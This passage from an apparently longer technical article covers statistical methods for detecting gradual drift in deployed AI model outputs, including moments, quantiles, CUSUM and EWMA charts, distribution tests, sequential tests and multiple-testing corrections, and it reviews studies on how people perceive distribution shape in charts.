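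Larger samples help less than one might expect. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew repeated samples from that same log-normal distribution. Even with 1,000 scores per sample, the great majority of skewness and kurtosis estimates fell far from the true values. They also computed 95% confidence intervals for kurtosis from 1,000 samples of 100 scores, and none contained the true value. They advise against calculating kurtosis routinely. Their simulations are a better reason for caution than their report of finding only two practical applications, one of them in an unpublished manuscript. That small number reflects the limits of their search more than the usefulness of kurtosis, since Cox mentions the heavy use of both shape measures in financial time series.

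Part of the error arises because, as Cox explains, the kurtosis of n values can't exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), whatever distribution they come from. For the five answers above, the limit is 3.25, so the kurtosis of 3.1 could hardly have been higher even if the last answer had run to 10,000 words. In Cox's simulation, samples of 50 from the log-normal distribution had an average kurtosis of 11.8, about a tenth of the true value, and an average skewness of 2.6 instead of 6.2.

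A monitoring team can mistake the effect of sample size for a shift. If it compares a segment with 50 answers a day against a reference window of 10,000, the segment will appear to have much lighter tails even if both come from the same distribution. The team should compare skewness or kurtosis only between windows of equal size. It can draw random subsets of 50 answers from the reference window and see where the segment's figure falls among theirs.

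### A rare large change and a common small one

Sensitivity to extreme outputs is also the reason to consider these figures at all. Take a score that is normal in the reference window, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a current window of 1,000 outputs. Assume the reference window is much larger, so that its own error is negligible. A share p of the outputs then moves up by d standard deviations. The new moments about the mean are

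mean = pd

m₂ = 1 + p(1 − p)d²

m₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³

m₄ = 3 + 6p(1 − p)d² + p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]d⁴.

In a rare large change, 1% of outputs move by 4. The mean becomes 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and the variance becomes 1 + 0.0099 × 16 = 1.158. The third central moment is 0.0099 × 0.98 × 64 = 0.621, so skewness is 0.621 / 1.158^1.5 = 0.50. The fourth central moment is 3 + 0.950 + 2.459 = 6.41, so kurtosis is 6.41 / 1.158² = 4.78, a rise of 1.78 from 3.

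A common small change moves 20% of outputs by 0.5. The mean becomes 0.10 and the variance becomes 1 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 1.04. Skewness is only 0.012 / 1.04^1.5 = 0.011, and kurtosis is 3.245 / 1.04² = 3.0004.

Dividing each change by its normal standard error at n = 1,000 puts the figures on one scale. The table also includes the median, the 99th percentile (the value that 1% of outputs exceed), and a case where one of the 1,000 outputs is 10 standard deviations above the mean.

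| Movement in standard errors | 1% of outputs move by 4 | 20% of outputs move by 0.5 | One output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Skewness | 6.4 | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| Kurtosis | 11.5 | 0.0 | 50 |
| Median | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 99th percentile | 5.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Rare large changes show up in the higher moments, and common small ones in the mean. A team that plots only the average could miss that an assistant has started giving one customer in a hundred a bizarre answer, while plotting only kurtosis could hide a slight decline affecting a fifth of customers. With 10,000 outputs, every movement in the first two columns would be about three times as large, and the rare change would be visible even in the mean, at 4 standard errors.

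The advantage of kurtosis is greatest early in a slow shift. If the share of outputs that move by 4 rises from zero, the expected kurtosis is three standard errors above normal when the share reaches 0.2%, while the expected mean is not three standard errors above normal until the share reaches 2.4%. But 0.2% of 1,000 is only two outputs, which a reviewer could reasonably attribute to chance.

The last column shows how much one extreme output can distort kurtosis. Suppose the assistant once gets stuck repeating a sentence until it reaches the maximum length. That output contributes 10⁴ / 1,000 = 10 to the fourth moment, all the others together contribute 3, and kurtosis jumps to 10.7. On the kurtosis chart, this harmless accident looks more than four times as serious as a lasting change to 1% of the outputs. A reviewer who gets a kurtosis flag should first list the ten most extreme outputs,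 then recompute kurtosis without the largest one.

### Sturdier alternatives

Quantiles are usually better for the tails. The 99th percentile moved by 5.4 standard errors in the rare change, nearly as much as skewness, but by only 0.3 when a single output was abnormal. It is also easier to explain, as in "one answer in a hundred is longer than 900 words". However, quantiles are somewhat less sensitive to ordinary shifts. For normal data, the median's standard error is 25% larger than the mean's, according to Harding, Tremblay and Cousineau (2014), in *Standard errors*. Extreme quantiles also need enough data. In a segment with 50 answers a day, the 99th percentile is roughly the longest answer, and the 90th would be more stable.

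The standard error of a quantile depends on how densely the scores lie around it, so the normal formula fails here too. When Harding and colleagues drew samples from a strongly skewed distribution, the formula greatly understated the standard error of the upper quartile.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the data at each end before averaging. Dropping the top and bottom 5% suits a score with frequent glitches, such as response times that include network failures. This trimmed mean would move by about 3 standard errors in the common small change, almost as much as the ordinary mean, but by only 0.6 in the rare change, because trimming removes most of the affected outputs. A team that plots a trimmed mean should therefore plot an upper quantile beside it. The team can measure spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median and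 is barely affected by one extreme output.

Cox also mentions L-moments, which Hosking described in 1990. They measure the same general properties as ordinary moments but use the sorted scores without raising them to powers. The second L-moment is half the average gap between two randomly chosen outputs. For the fourth, imagine drawing four outputs at random and sorting them:

λ₄ = ¼ × average of [(largest − smallest) − 3 × (second largest − second smallest)].

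Dividing λ₄ by the second L-moment gives L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a normal distribution and can't exceed 1. The stray output that raised ordinary kurtosis from 3 to 10.7 raises L-kurtosis only from 0.123 to 0.135. L-moments exist whenever the mean does, and they depend much less on sample size, so they are a good choice for comparing the shape of heavy-tailed scores across segments, particularly small ones. Few reviewers will know them, though, so a chart of L-kurtosis needs an explanation or a histogram next to it.

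The simplest improvement for lengths is to take logarithms before computing anything. A 10% increase then adds 0.095 to every score, whether the answer had 20 words or 2,000. If lengths are log-normal, as in *FineServe*, the transformed scores are normal and the standard errors in the table apply. If they are exponential, as in *ServeGen*, the logarithm overcorrects and leaves a long tail of very short answers, but kurtosis still falls from 9 to 5.4.

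Kurtosis may be unsafe even on a log scale. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* fitted distributions to the lengths of repeated answers to each prompt. A log-normal distribution was adequate for only 60% of prompts, while a heavier-tailed distribution, for which the kurtosis of the logarithm is infinite, was adequate for 91%. The mean and standard deviation of the logarithms are safer to plot. Empty answers have no logarithm, so the team should count them separately. If it pays by the token, it should also keep the ordinary mean, because the bill depends on total length.

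The team needs a realistic standard error for each figure. One option is the bootstrap. The MathWorks page for the Matlab function *skseboot* recommends it for skewness and kurtosis, following Wright and Herrington. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, with replacement, recomputes the figure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. But no resample can contain an answer longer than the longest one observed, so the bootstrap can understate the error when the distribution has heavy tails. The basic version also assumes that outputs are independent, which the shop's answers are not.

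The shop's own history includes those effects, so the team can compute the figure for each of, say, 60 past days and use the standard deviation of the 60 values. Whole days are better than hours, since in one *ServeGen* workload the average output length fell by 18% between midnight and afternoon. If the assistant was already drifting during those 60 days, the drift will inflate the estimate and make later flags less sensitive. The team can largely avoid this by taking the standard deviation of the differences between consecutive days and dividing it by √2, because a slow drift adds almost nothing from one day to the next.

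## Setting flags that react to slow change

A flag rule turns a series of daily figures into a decision about whether to call a reviewer. The charts below all start from the same quantity,

x_t = (figure on day t − reference mean) / standard error.

A day with 200 refusals, against the usual 180, gives x = 20 / 13.3 = 1.5. If the assistant hasn't changed, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reference mean has to come from a fixed window, because the mean of a rolling window would move with a slow drift and hide it.

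### Shewhart charts and run rules

Walter Shewhart devised the oldest of these charts for factories in the 1920s. It raises a flag on any day when x is above 3 or below −3. For normally distributed figures, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days. The average number of checks until a flag goes up is called the average run length, and it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from the statistics software company SigmaXL, gives a figure of 370.4 observations for this chart when nothing has changed. Even so, half of all unchanged series produce their first false flag within 257 days.

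A Shewhart chart tests each day's value separately. Ten days in a row at x = 2 would be extremely unlikely in an unchanged assistant, but none of them would raise a flag. Run rules flag unlikely patterns across several days. Lloyd Nelson published a widely used set of eight in 1984. One of them raises a flag when nine points in a row lie on the same side of the mean. In an unchanged series this happens about once every 511 days, so adding the rule to the three-sigma limits shortens the interval between false flags from 370 days to roughly 215.

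Another of Nelson's rules flags six points in a row that keep rising or keep falling, but it hardly responds to slow change. If the true average rises by 0.02 standard errors a day, the difference between consecutive days is still almost entirely noise, and the chance that six given points rise in order is only about a sixth higher than if the average were constant.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

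An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) replaces each day's figure with a running average that favours recent days:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}, starting from z₀ = 0.

With λ = 0.1, today's figure has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. Averaging reduces the noise, so the limits can be much tighter than ±3. They are

±L √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] ),

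which for λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814 settle at ±0.65. A smaller λ suits smaller shifts, but it also makes the average slower to follow a large one.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily excess over a small allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

A flag goes up when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. For the shop, this means adding up the refusals above about 187 a day and raising a flag when the total passes 67. If x is 0.8, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.9 on four days, S is 0.3, 1.2, 1.0 and 2.4. No single day looks unusual, but if x then averages 1.1, S passes 5 after about five more days. On an ordinary day x − k is negative on average, so S keeps falling back to zero and old noise doesn't build up.

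When a CUSUM raises a flag, the last day S was zero is an estimate of when the change began, and a reviewer can look up that date in the release log. The estimate will usually be late for a gradual shift, because the sum doesn't grow steadily until the drift exceeds the allowance.

The table shows average run lengths, in days, for a sudden and lasting shift in the mean. The bottom row shows why many teams run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together.

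| Shift in standard errors | Three-sigma limits | EWMA (λ = 0.1, L = 2.814) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false flags) | 370 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 31 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

### One slow drift, with and without noise

Most published run lengths are for sudden shifts like these. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* notes that control-chart research has concentrated on sudden shifts, although drift is frequent in industry, and that the literature recommends the EWMA and the CUSUM for drift. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared the charts described above, with and without run rules, for a mean that changes steadily.

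Take the drift of 0.02 standard errors a day from before, about one extra refusal every four days. Without noise, x would be exactly 0.02t, and it would reach the three-sigma limit on day 150. The CUSUM would start to grow on day 26, once 0.02t exceeds the allowance of 0.5. After m days of growth it would be

0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + m) = 0.01 × m(m + 1),

which first exceeds 5 when m = 22. That is day 47, more than three months before the Shewhart chart.

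Noise in real figures makes both charts flag earlier. On day t the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 1 − Φ(3 − 0.02t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Combining these chances over successive days gives an average first flag on about day 57. The true average is then only 1.1 standard errors above the reference, but by then the daily chance of crossing the limit is about 3%, and the smaller chances on earlier days have added up. For the CUSUM, following the distribution of S from day to day gives an average first flag on about day 36. Noise therefore reduces the gap between the two charts' first flags from 103 days to about 21.

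| Rule | Days between false flags | Flag without noise | Average flag with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits, daily | 370 | day 150 | about day 57 |
| The same plus nine in a row | about 215 | day 9 | about day 42 |
| EWMA | 500 | day 42 | about day 35 |
| CUSUM | 465 | day 47 | about day 36 |
| Three-sigma limits, weekly averages | about 2,600 | day 63 | about day 52 |

The calculations assume that daily figures are independent and normally distributed, and that the charts start at zero when the drift begins. Ignoring noise can be misleading, as the second row shows. Without noise, every day would lie above the reference and the run rule would raise a flag on day 9, but no real chart would do so reliably.

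The CUSUM's timing is also more predictable. About 80% of its first flags come between days 22 and 50, compared with days 26 to 84 for daily three-sigma (Shewhart) limits. On average, the CUSUM raises its flag when the assistant refuses about 10 more questions a day than at the start, and the Shewhart limits do so when it refuses 15 more.

A chart of weekly averages detects this drift slightly sooner than a daily chart and produces a seventh as many false flags. Averaging seven days reduces the noise by a factor of √7, so the three-sigma limit falls from 3 daily standard errors to 1.13. But a sudden break could go unnoticed until the end of the week, so the team would still need a daily check with a wide limit.

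Fine-tuning the CUSUM matters less. Halving the allowance to 0.25 and raising the limit to about 8.4 keeps the false alarm rate the same, but without noise the flag comes only five days earlier, on day 42 instead of day 47.

These charts can be much less reliable on real data because the team has to estimate the reference mean. An average over 30 days is typically off by 0.18 daily standard errors, and an error of that size shortens the interval between the CUSUM's false flags from 465 days to about 220. A longer reference period helps, provided that the assistant wasn't already drifting during it.

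Dependence between days is a bigger problem. If busy or difficult days tend to follow one another, so that consecutive figures have a correlation of 0.3, the CUSUM counts the same disturbance several times, and the interval between false flags falls from 465 days to around 50. Xie argues that for language models, the relevant change may be in the distribution of a score given what came before. A team can check for this approximately by forecasting each day's figure from the weekday and the previous day's result, then charting the forecast errors. Alternatively, it can chart the raw figures and choose the limit by running the chart many times on stretches of its past data, shuffled in blocks of a few weeks to preserve the dependence within each block.

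### Comparing whole distributions

A chart of the mean can't detect a change that doesn't affect the mean. A two-sample test instead compares all the scores in the current and reference windows. Most such tests start from the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of scores at or below x. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that checks AI data, describes the kinds of change that several of these tests respond to.

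The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. It responds best to shifts in the middle of the distribution, where the curves are steepest, and less well to changes in the tails. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps at every observed score, so many small gaps in the same direction can count for more than one large one. DataEval recommends it for slow, diffuse changes such as ageing sensors. The Anderson–Darling test divides the squared gaps by F(1 − F), which gives extra weight to both tails. It detects rare extreme outputs better, but it may also react to practically unimportant noise in the tails.

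The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is better at detecting a small shift in many outputs than a large shift in a few, as the two changes from the section on moments show. With 10,000 scores in each window, the test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.9 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. When 20% of outputs move up by half a standard deviation, the largest gap is 3.9 points, which the test should detect easily. When 1% of outputs move up by four standard deviations, the gap can't exceed one point, so the test will probably miss the change, though it may matter more to the customers affected.

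Kernel tests handle scores with many dimensions, such as embeddings. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between them.

If the two windows come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel out. With a suitable kernel, the MMD can in principle detect any difference between distributions. To check whether a positive value could be due to chance, software uses the same shuffling method as Rauba and colleagues. In practice, the result depends on the kernel width the team chooses, which determines how close two outputs must be to count as similar. The computation also grows with the square of the sample size, so a team with 10,000 answers a day will probably have to test only a sample of them.

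If a window is large enough, a test will find differences too small to matter. To avoid this, DataEval calculates one of its tests as if the window never held more than 75 outputs, so the test ignores shifts in the average below roughly 0.2 standard deviations. This cap is risky for gradual change, because a drift may stay below that threshold for months. It is safer to keep the full sample and report the size of the difference next to the test result. Dolin and colleagues also point out that all the standard two-sample tests assume independent observations within each window. The shop's answers violate that assumption, which can make an ordinary day look like a significant shift.

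The choice of score can matter more than the choice of test. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route customer messages. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that were partly or wholly from a different source. When the subject matter changed completely, a CUSUM on the distance between new inputs and earlier ones raised a flag in 97% to 98% of streams, on average within about 12 items. When only the mix of correct answers changed, the CUSUMs and a windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, all applied to confidence, risk or distance scores, detected at most 1% of the shifts. Each input still looked normal, and the model was as confident as before. A chi-squared test on how often the model chose each option detected 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after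 about 36 items.

The changes in this experiment were abrupt, so we can infer little about slow drift from the delays. But the blind spot would be the same no matter how slowly the mix changed. The experiment also shows that limits are hard to set exactly. Saeed and colleagues used simulation to choose limits that would keep false alarms to 5% of unchanged streams, but observed rates between 2% and 10% on new streams. They conclude that their calibration was somewhat optimistic, though each rate came from only 50 streams, so chance could explain much of the excess over 5%.

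### Why a daily test loses its guarantee

A two-sample test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, but the chance is higher for a monitoring team that runs it every day and investigates the first positive result. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) calculated that 81 tests on separate windows have a 98.4% chance (1 − 0.95⁸¹) of producing at least one false alarm. They also ran a simulation that tested the mean of the first 20 observations, then the first 21, and so on up to 100. These samples overlap heavily, so consecutive tests give similar results, but the chance of at least one false alarm was still 23%, and it would approach 100% if the testing continued indefinitely.

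Their remedy was a change-point model that another research group had developed. After each new observation, the model splits the series at every possible point and compares the two parts. It then compares the largest difference with a limit that rises over time to allow for the repeated testing. The split with the largest difference is also an estimate of when the change began.

Ackerman and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier on nine of the ten digits and monitored its confidence in its predictions. Each test series had 50 batches of 20 images of those nine digits, followed by 50 batches into which they mixed the omitted digit. In the gradual versions, the omitted digit's share rose by five percentage points per batch or, in the slowest case, every three batches. They repeated each scenario 50 times for each of eight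 omitted digits.

The change-point model based on the Cramér–von Mises test kept its false alarm rate near the intended 5%. The version based on Student's t-test, which compares means, had a rate of about 10%. Two ordinary t-test procedures that didn't correct for repeated testing did far worse, and one of them nearly always raised a false alarm before the new digit appeared. The gradual changes and a sudden change affecting a quarter of the images took the longest to detect. The experiment is old, and five points per batch is fast compared with the drifts considered here, but uncorrected daily tests are just as much a problem for language models.

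### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Some sequential tests keep their guarantee however often someone looks at them. An easy way to understand them is as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the refusal rate has risen from 1.8% to 2.4%. Each refusal multiplies the stake by 2.4/1.8 = 1.333, and each answer multiplies it by 97.6/98.2 = 0.9939. If the true rate is still 1.8%, the average multiplier is

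0.018 × 1.333 + 0.982 × 0.9939 = 1,

so the bet is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The team can check after every answer for as long as it likes and raise a flag when the stake reaches 20, and its lifetime chance of a false alarm will be at most 5%.

If the true rate is 2.4% from the start, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 3,200 answers, a third of a day's traffic. A change that starts later takes longer to detect, because the stake shrinks by a factor of more than 4,000 on a typical day without a change. After ten such days, the stake takes about nine days at the higher rate just to return to its starting value.

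The CUSUM solves this by taking the logarithm of the stake and never letting it fall below zero, as if the team topped up its stake to the starting amount whenever it fell below that. For normal daily figures and a suspected shift of one standard error, each day adds x − 0.5 to the logarithm, which is where the usual allowance of 0.5 comes from. Topping up the stake removes the lifetime guarantee, so a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, and the team can control only how often this happens on average. The CUSUM is still usually the better choice for a system that will run for years, because the team can tolerate an occasional false alarm more easily than a rule that becomes steadily slower to react.

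The lifetime guarantee is more attractive when a flag has disruptive consequences, such as taking a model out of service. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the error rate itself. The method raises a flag when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so continuous checking does not weaken it.

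Because labels are scarce, the method combines a few human labels with many gradings by another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

model-graded error rate on unlabelled outputs + (true error rate − model-graded error rate) on labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people have checked, it marks seven as wrong, while the people find five errors. The estimated error rate is 6% + (5% − 7%) = 4%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the guarantee holds even if the judge is poor. A poor judge only makes the estimate noisier and delays the flag. The full method also adjusts the judge's weight according to how well its past grades agreed with the labels.

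Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method, which combines labelled and unlabelled answers, raised a flag at around step 500, and the same procedure with labels alone raised one at around step 530. The quality of the judge model made more difference. With automatic weighting, the average flag came at step 509 with the weakest judge they tried and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised a flag at about step 760 and the labels-only version at about step 800, while a method with no labels never raised one during the test.

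These gains are real but modest, since the method saved only 30 of the 250 steps of delay in the first experiment. The delays were also long, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A team that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

The method also averages the error rate over the whole period since deployment, so a long good record hides a recent decline. If 4% of answers are wrong for 300 days and 8% are wrong after that, the average doesn't pass 5% for another 100 days, even if the team knows about every error. A team could restart the calculation every quarter while keeping the original error rate as the baseline. Each restart is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm, so the team would have to divide the total false-alarm probability it allows among the restarts.

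### Fifty scores with four moments each

Even a well-calibrated rule produces many false flags when a team applies it to many figures. Suppose the dashboard has 50 scores and shows the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each. That makes 200 figures a day. With three-sigma limits and normal sampling errors, the expected number of false flags is

200 × 0.0027 × 365 = 197 a year.

If the figures are independent, about 42% of days will have at least one flag by chance. Dependence between the figures makes flags cluster, as when one strange batch of answers shifts the variance, skewness and kurtosis together, but it doesn't change the yearly average. The assumption that the figures are normally distributed matters more, especially for skewness and kurtosis. Splitting the traffic into 20 segments would raise the total to about 3,900 flags a year, and reviewers may start closing flags unread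 long before it gets that high.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of figures. If the team will accept one false flag a year across all 200 figures, each figure can have only one in 200 years. This raises the daily limit from 3 to about 4.35 standard errors. A Shewhart chart then flags a drift of 0.02 a day on about day 124 on average, instead of day 57. To achieve the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM's limit has to rise from 5 to about 10, but this delays its average flag only from about day 36 to day 50. Monitoring more figures therefore strengthens the case for a chart that accumulates evidence.

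False discovery rate methods control the share of flags that are false instead of the chance of any false flag. The usual procedure sorts the day's p-values (each the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest. With 200 figures and a target of 10%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0005 for its figure to be flagged on its own, but if the 20th smallest is below 0.01, all 20 figures are flagged. This works well for a model update that moves many figures a little, but it helps little with drift in a single figure, which has to pass nearly the same strict limit as under Bonferroni.

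The basic procedure covers one day's batch of tests, but monitoring keeps producing new ones. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend online versions for teams with many monitors. They name SAFFRON, which adjusts the limit for each new test based on earlier results, and e-BH, which applies the sorting procedure to betting stakes like the one above instead of p-values.

Before adopting any of these, the team should remove figures that add no information, such as the higher moments of yes-or-no markers. If 20 of the 50 scores are such markers, plotting only their rates removes 60 figures and 59 expected false flags a year without slowing detection. Checking weekly averages once a week would cut the remaining false flags by a factor of seven.

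### Adjusted CUSUMs on chest X-rays

A hospital study shows how these issues combine. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial AI products for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The team ran the products on past X-rays from two NHS trusts, 898 from one and 564 from the other, and had no correct diagnoses to check the results against.

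A plain chart of how often the AI reports a finding would react whenever older or sicker patients arrived. The platform therefore used a risk-adjusted CUSUM. For each finding, a statistical model fitted to early cases predicts the probability p that the AI will report it, given the patient's age and sex. In the standard form of this chart, each X-ray then adds

y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

to the sum, where y is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 otherwise. This is the logarithm of the betting multiplier from before. Here the bet is that the odds of a report have changed by a factor R, which Luis and colleagues set to 2 for increases and ½ for decreases. With R = 2 and p = 10%, a reported finding adds 0.60 and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50%, a report adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising.

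No simple formula gives the right limit when p differs for every patient. The team simulated 5,000 series with no change for each finding and chose the limit that about 5% of them would cross. Most findings stayed within their limits. For the first product, the charts indicated an increase in reports of one type of lung opacity and decreases in reports of aortic calcification and of an unfolded aorta. For the second, they indicated an increase in reports of a mass in the middle of the chest.

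These four signals are hard to interpret. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, with no correction for the number of charts. If each of the two products had 20 findings, charting both directions would give 80 charts, and chance alone would produce four signals on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so a real change would have had to come from the images or the patients. The adjustment covered only age and sex. The study shows that hospitals can run such charts, but it included no planted shifts, so it can't show how reliably the charts detect a change.

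The study also used CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Four clinicians at each trust reviewed 18 cases in each of ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's output. At one trust, the fitted trend in agreement rose from about 70% to 83% over the sessions. The increase was statistically significant when the four clinicians' results were pooled, but none of their individual CUSUMs crossed its limit. A slow change that affects several series can be too small to detect in any one of them, so a team that monitors segments separately should also chart their combined figure. The reason for the rise was unclear, since the clinicians could have been learning when to trust the AI or could have stopped checking it.

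The AI-output charts cover only one of the two trusts because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. Such a short retention period would also seriously hinder the investigation of gradual shift. By the time the average CUSUM flags the drift of 0.02 a day, the outputs from the first days would be gone, and a reviewer could not compare them with current ones.

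## What people see in statistical displays

Reviewers look at charts when a flag goes off, and those charts may also be their only chance of catching a shift that is too slow or too unusual to set off a flag. Vision scientists have tested whether people can perceive the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of sets of objects such as moving dots or coloured disks, and data visualization researchers have tested how accurately people read such properties from charts. None of the experiments below used an AI system's outputs, so applying their results to monitoring takes some inference.

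### Moving dots and coloured disks

Waskom, Asfour and Kiani (2018), in *Perceptual insensitivity to higher-order statistical moments of coherent random dot motion*, tested five people's sensitivity to all four moments. The observers looked at a field of white dots drifting across a black screen. The dots' directions followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. In one small circular patch the directions followed a different distribution, and the observers had to move their eyes to the patch as soon as they found it. The patch could differ in its mean (by 5 to 25 degrees), its standard deviation (up to 50 degrees), its skewness (0.6 or 0.85 in either direction) or its kurtosis. The observers had trained over several sessions and heard different tones for correct answers and mistakes.

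Over 5,349 trials, the observers found the patch more often than chance when its mean or standard deviation differed. Each extra degree of difference in the mean raised the odds of finding it by about 16%, and each extra degree of difference in the standard deviation raised them by about 11%. When only the skewness or kurtosis differed, the observers did no better than chance. All five observers showed this pattern. Waskom and colleagues did not measure thresholds, the smallest changes that people can reliably detect, but the observers did better than chance even with the smallest shift in the mean, 5 degrees, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

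The dots contained enough information to detect the skewness. The patch displayed roughly 600 coherent dot movements a second, and in a sample of that size a skewness of 0.85 is more than eight standard errors from zero. Waskom and colleagues therefore used a standard model of how the brain detects motion to look for where the visual system loses this information. Each of the model's motion detectors responds to a broad range of directions, which blurs the distribution. A change in the mean or spread remains detectable after the blurring, but differences in skewness and kurtosis almost disappear. They reappeared when the model was given more narrowly tuned detectors.

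Atchley and Andersen had found the same pattern in 1995 with dots that moved at different speeds. But people are visually sensitive to skewness in some cases. Waskom and colleagues cite earlier work in which people perceived positively skewed brightness across a surface as gloss.

In *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021) had 18 observers search for one oddly coloured diamond among 35 whose colours came from a fixed distribution. After three or four searches, the observers saw two new sets of diamonds and chose the one that looked more like the earlier sets. They could do this when the sets differed in average colour or in spread, but they performed at chance when one set had a normal distribution and the other a uniform one, in which every colour in the range is equally common.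 Both distributions are symmetrical, so this tested kurtosis, not skewness. The difference in kurtosis was modest, since the normal distribution was cut off at two standard deviations and had a kurtosis of about 2.4, compared with 1.8 for the uniform one.

In other sessions, the last task was another search, but the odd diamond could now have a colour that the observers had just learned to ignore. They were slowest to find it when that colour had been the most common, and faster the rarer the colour had been. A plot of search time against colour had the bell shape of the original distribution. The observers had evidently learned the shape, although they could not use it when asked to compare two sets.

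A third way of answering gave yet another result. In *Explicit Access to Detailed Feature Distribution Representations* (Khvostov, Golomb and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, observers saw 36 coloured disks for 0.8 seconds and then set a slider to show how many had a particular colour, from none to eight. Ten observers' answers rose and fell with the true frequencies, whether the colour distribution had one peak, had two peaks or was flat. In a second experiment, 17 observers' answers also reflected skewness. Simulations indicated that people had used the whole set and not just a few disks. A journal article, *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions* (2025), also reports the results for the symmetrical and two-peaked sets.

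Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. To choose between two sets by their shape, a person has to summarize each distribution and compare the summaries. The slider question concerns one colour at a time, and the researchers work out the shape afterwards from many answers. Someone could answer every slider question well without noticing that a set was skewed. Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Decoding Operators*, warn that the way people give their answers affects the results of chart experiments. For example, people who type numbers tend to round them. The stimuli also differed, because the colours stayed still while the dots moved. None of these experiments asked both kinds of question about the same skewed set, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

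For monitoring, the slider results suggest asking reviewers about particular kinds of output. "How many of these answers are longer than 600 words?" is probably a better question than "Does this distribution look more skewed?"

### Reading a distribution from a chart

Most dashboards show outputs as bars, points and lines, and reading those is a different skill. Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023), in *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*, tested this skill in 117 people recruited online. Each participant saw 48 charts of 50 or 200 values drawn from a normal distribution and used a slider to fit a bell curve over each one. The charts were histograms, dot plots, strip plots and box plots. A histogram has a bar for each interval of values, and a dot plot replaces each bar with a stack of dots, one per value. A strip plot draws a thin line for each value along a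 single axis, like a barcode. A box plot draws a box around the middle half of the values, with a line at the median and, in this study, whiskers reaching to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Chart | Average error in the mean (on an axis 20 units long) | Average error in the standard deviation | Usual direction of the error in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 0.31 | 32% | Too wide |
| Dot plot | 0.33 | 31% | Too wide |
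| Strip plot | 0.37 | 22% | No clear bias |
| Box plot | 0.24 | 31% | Too narrow |

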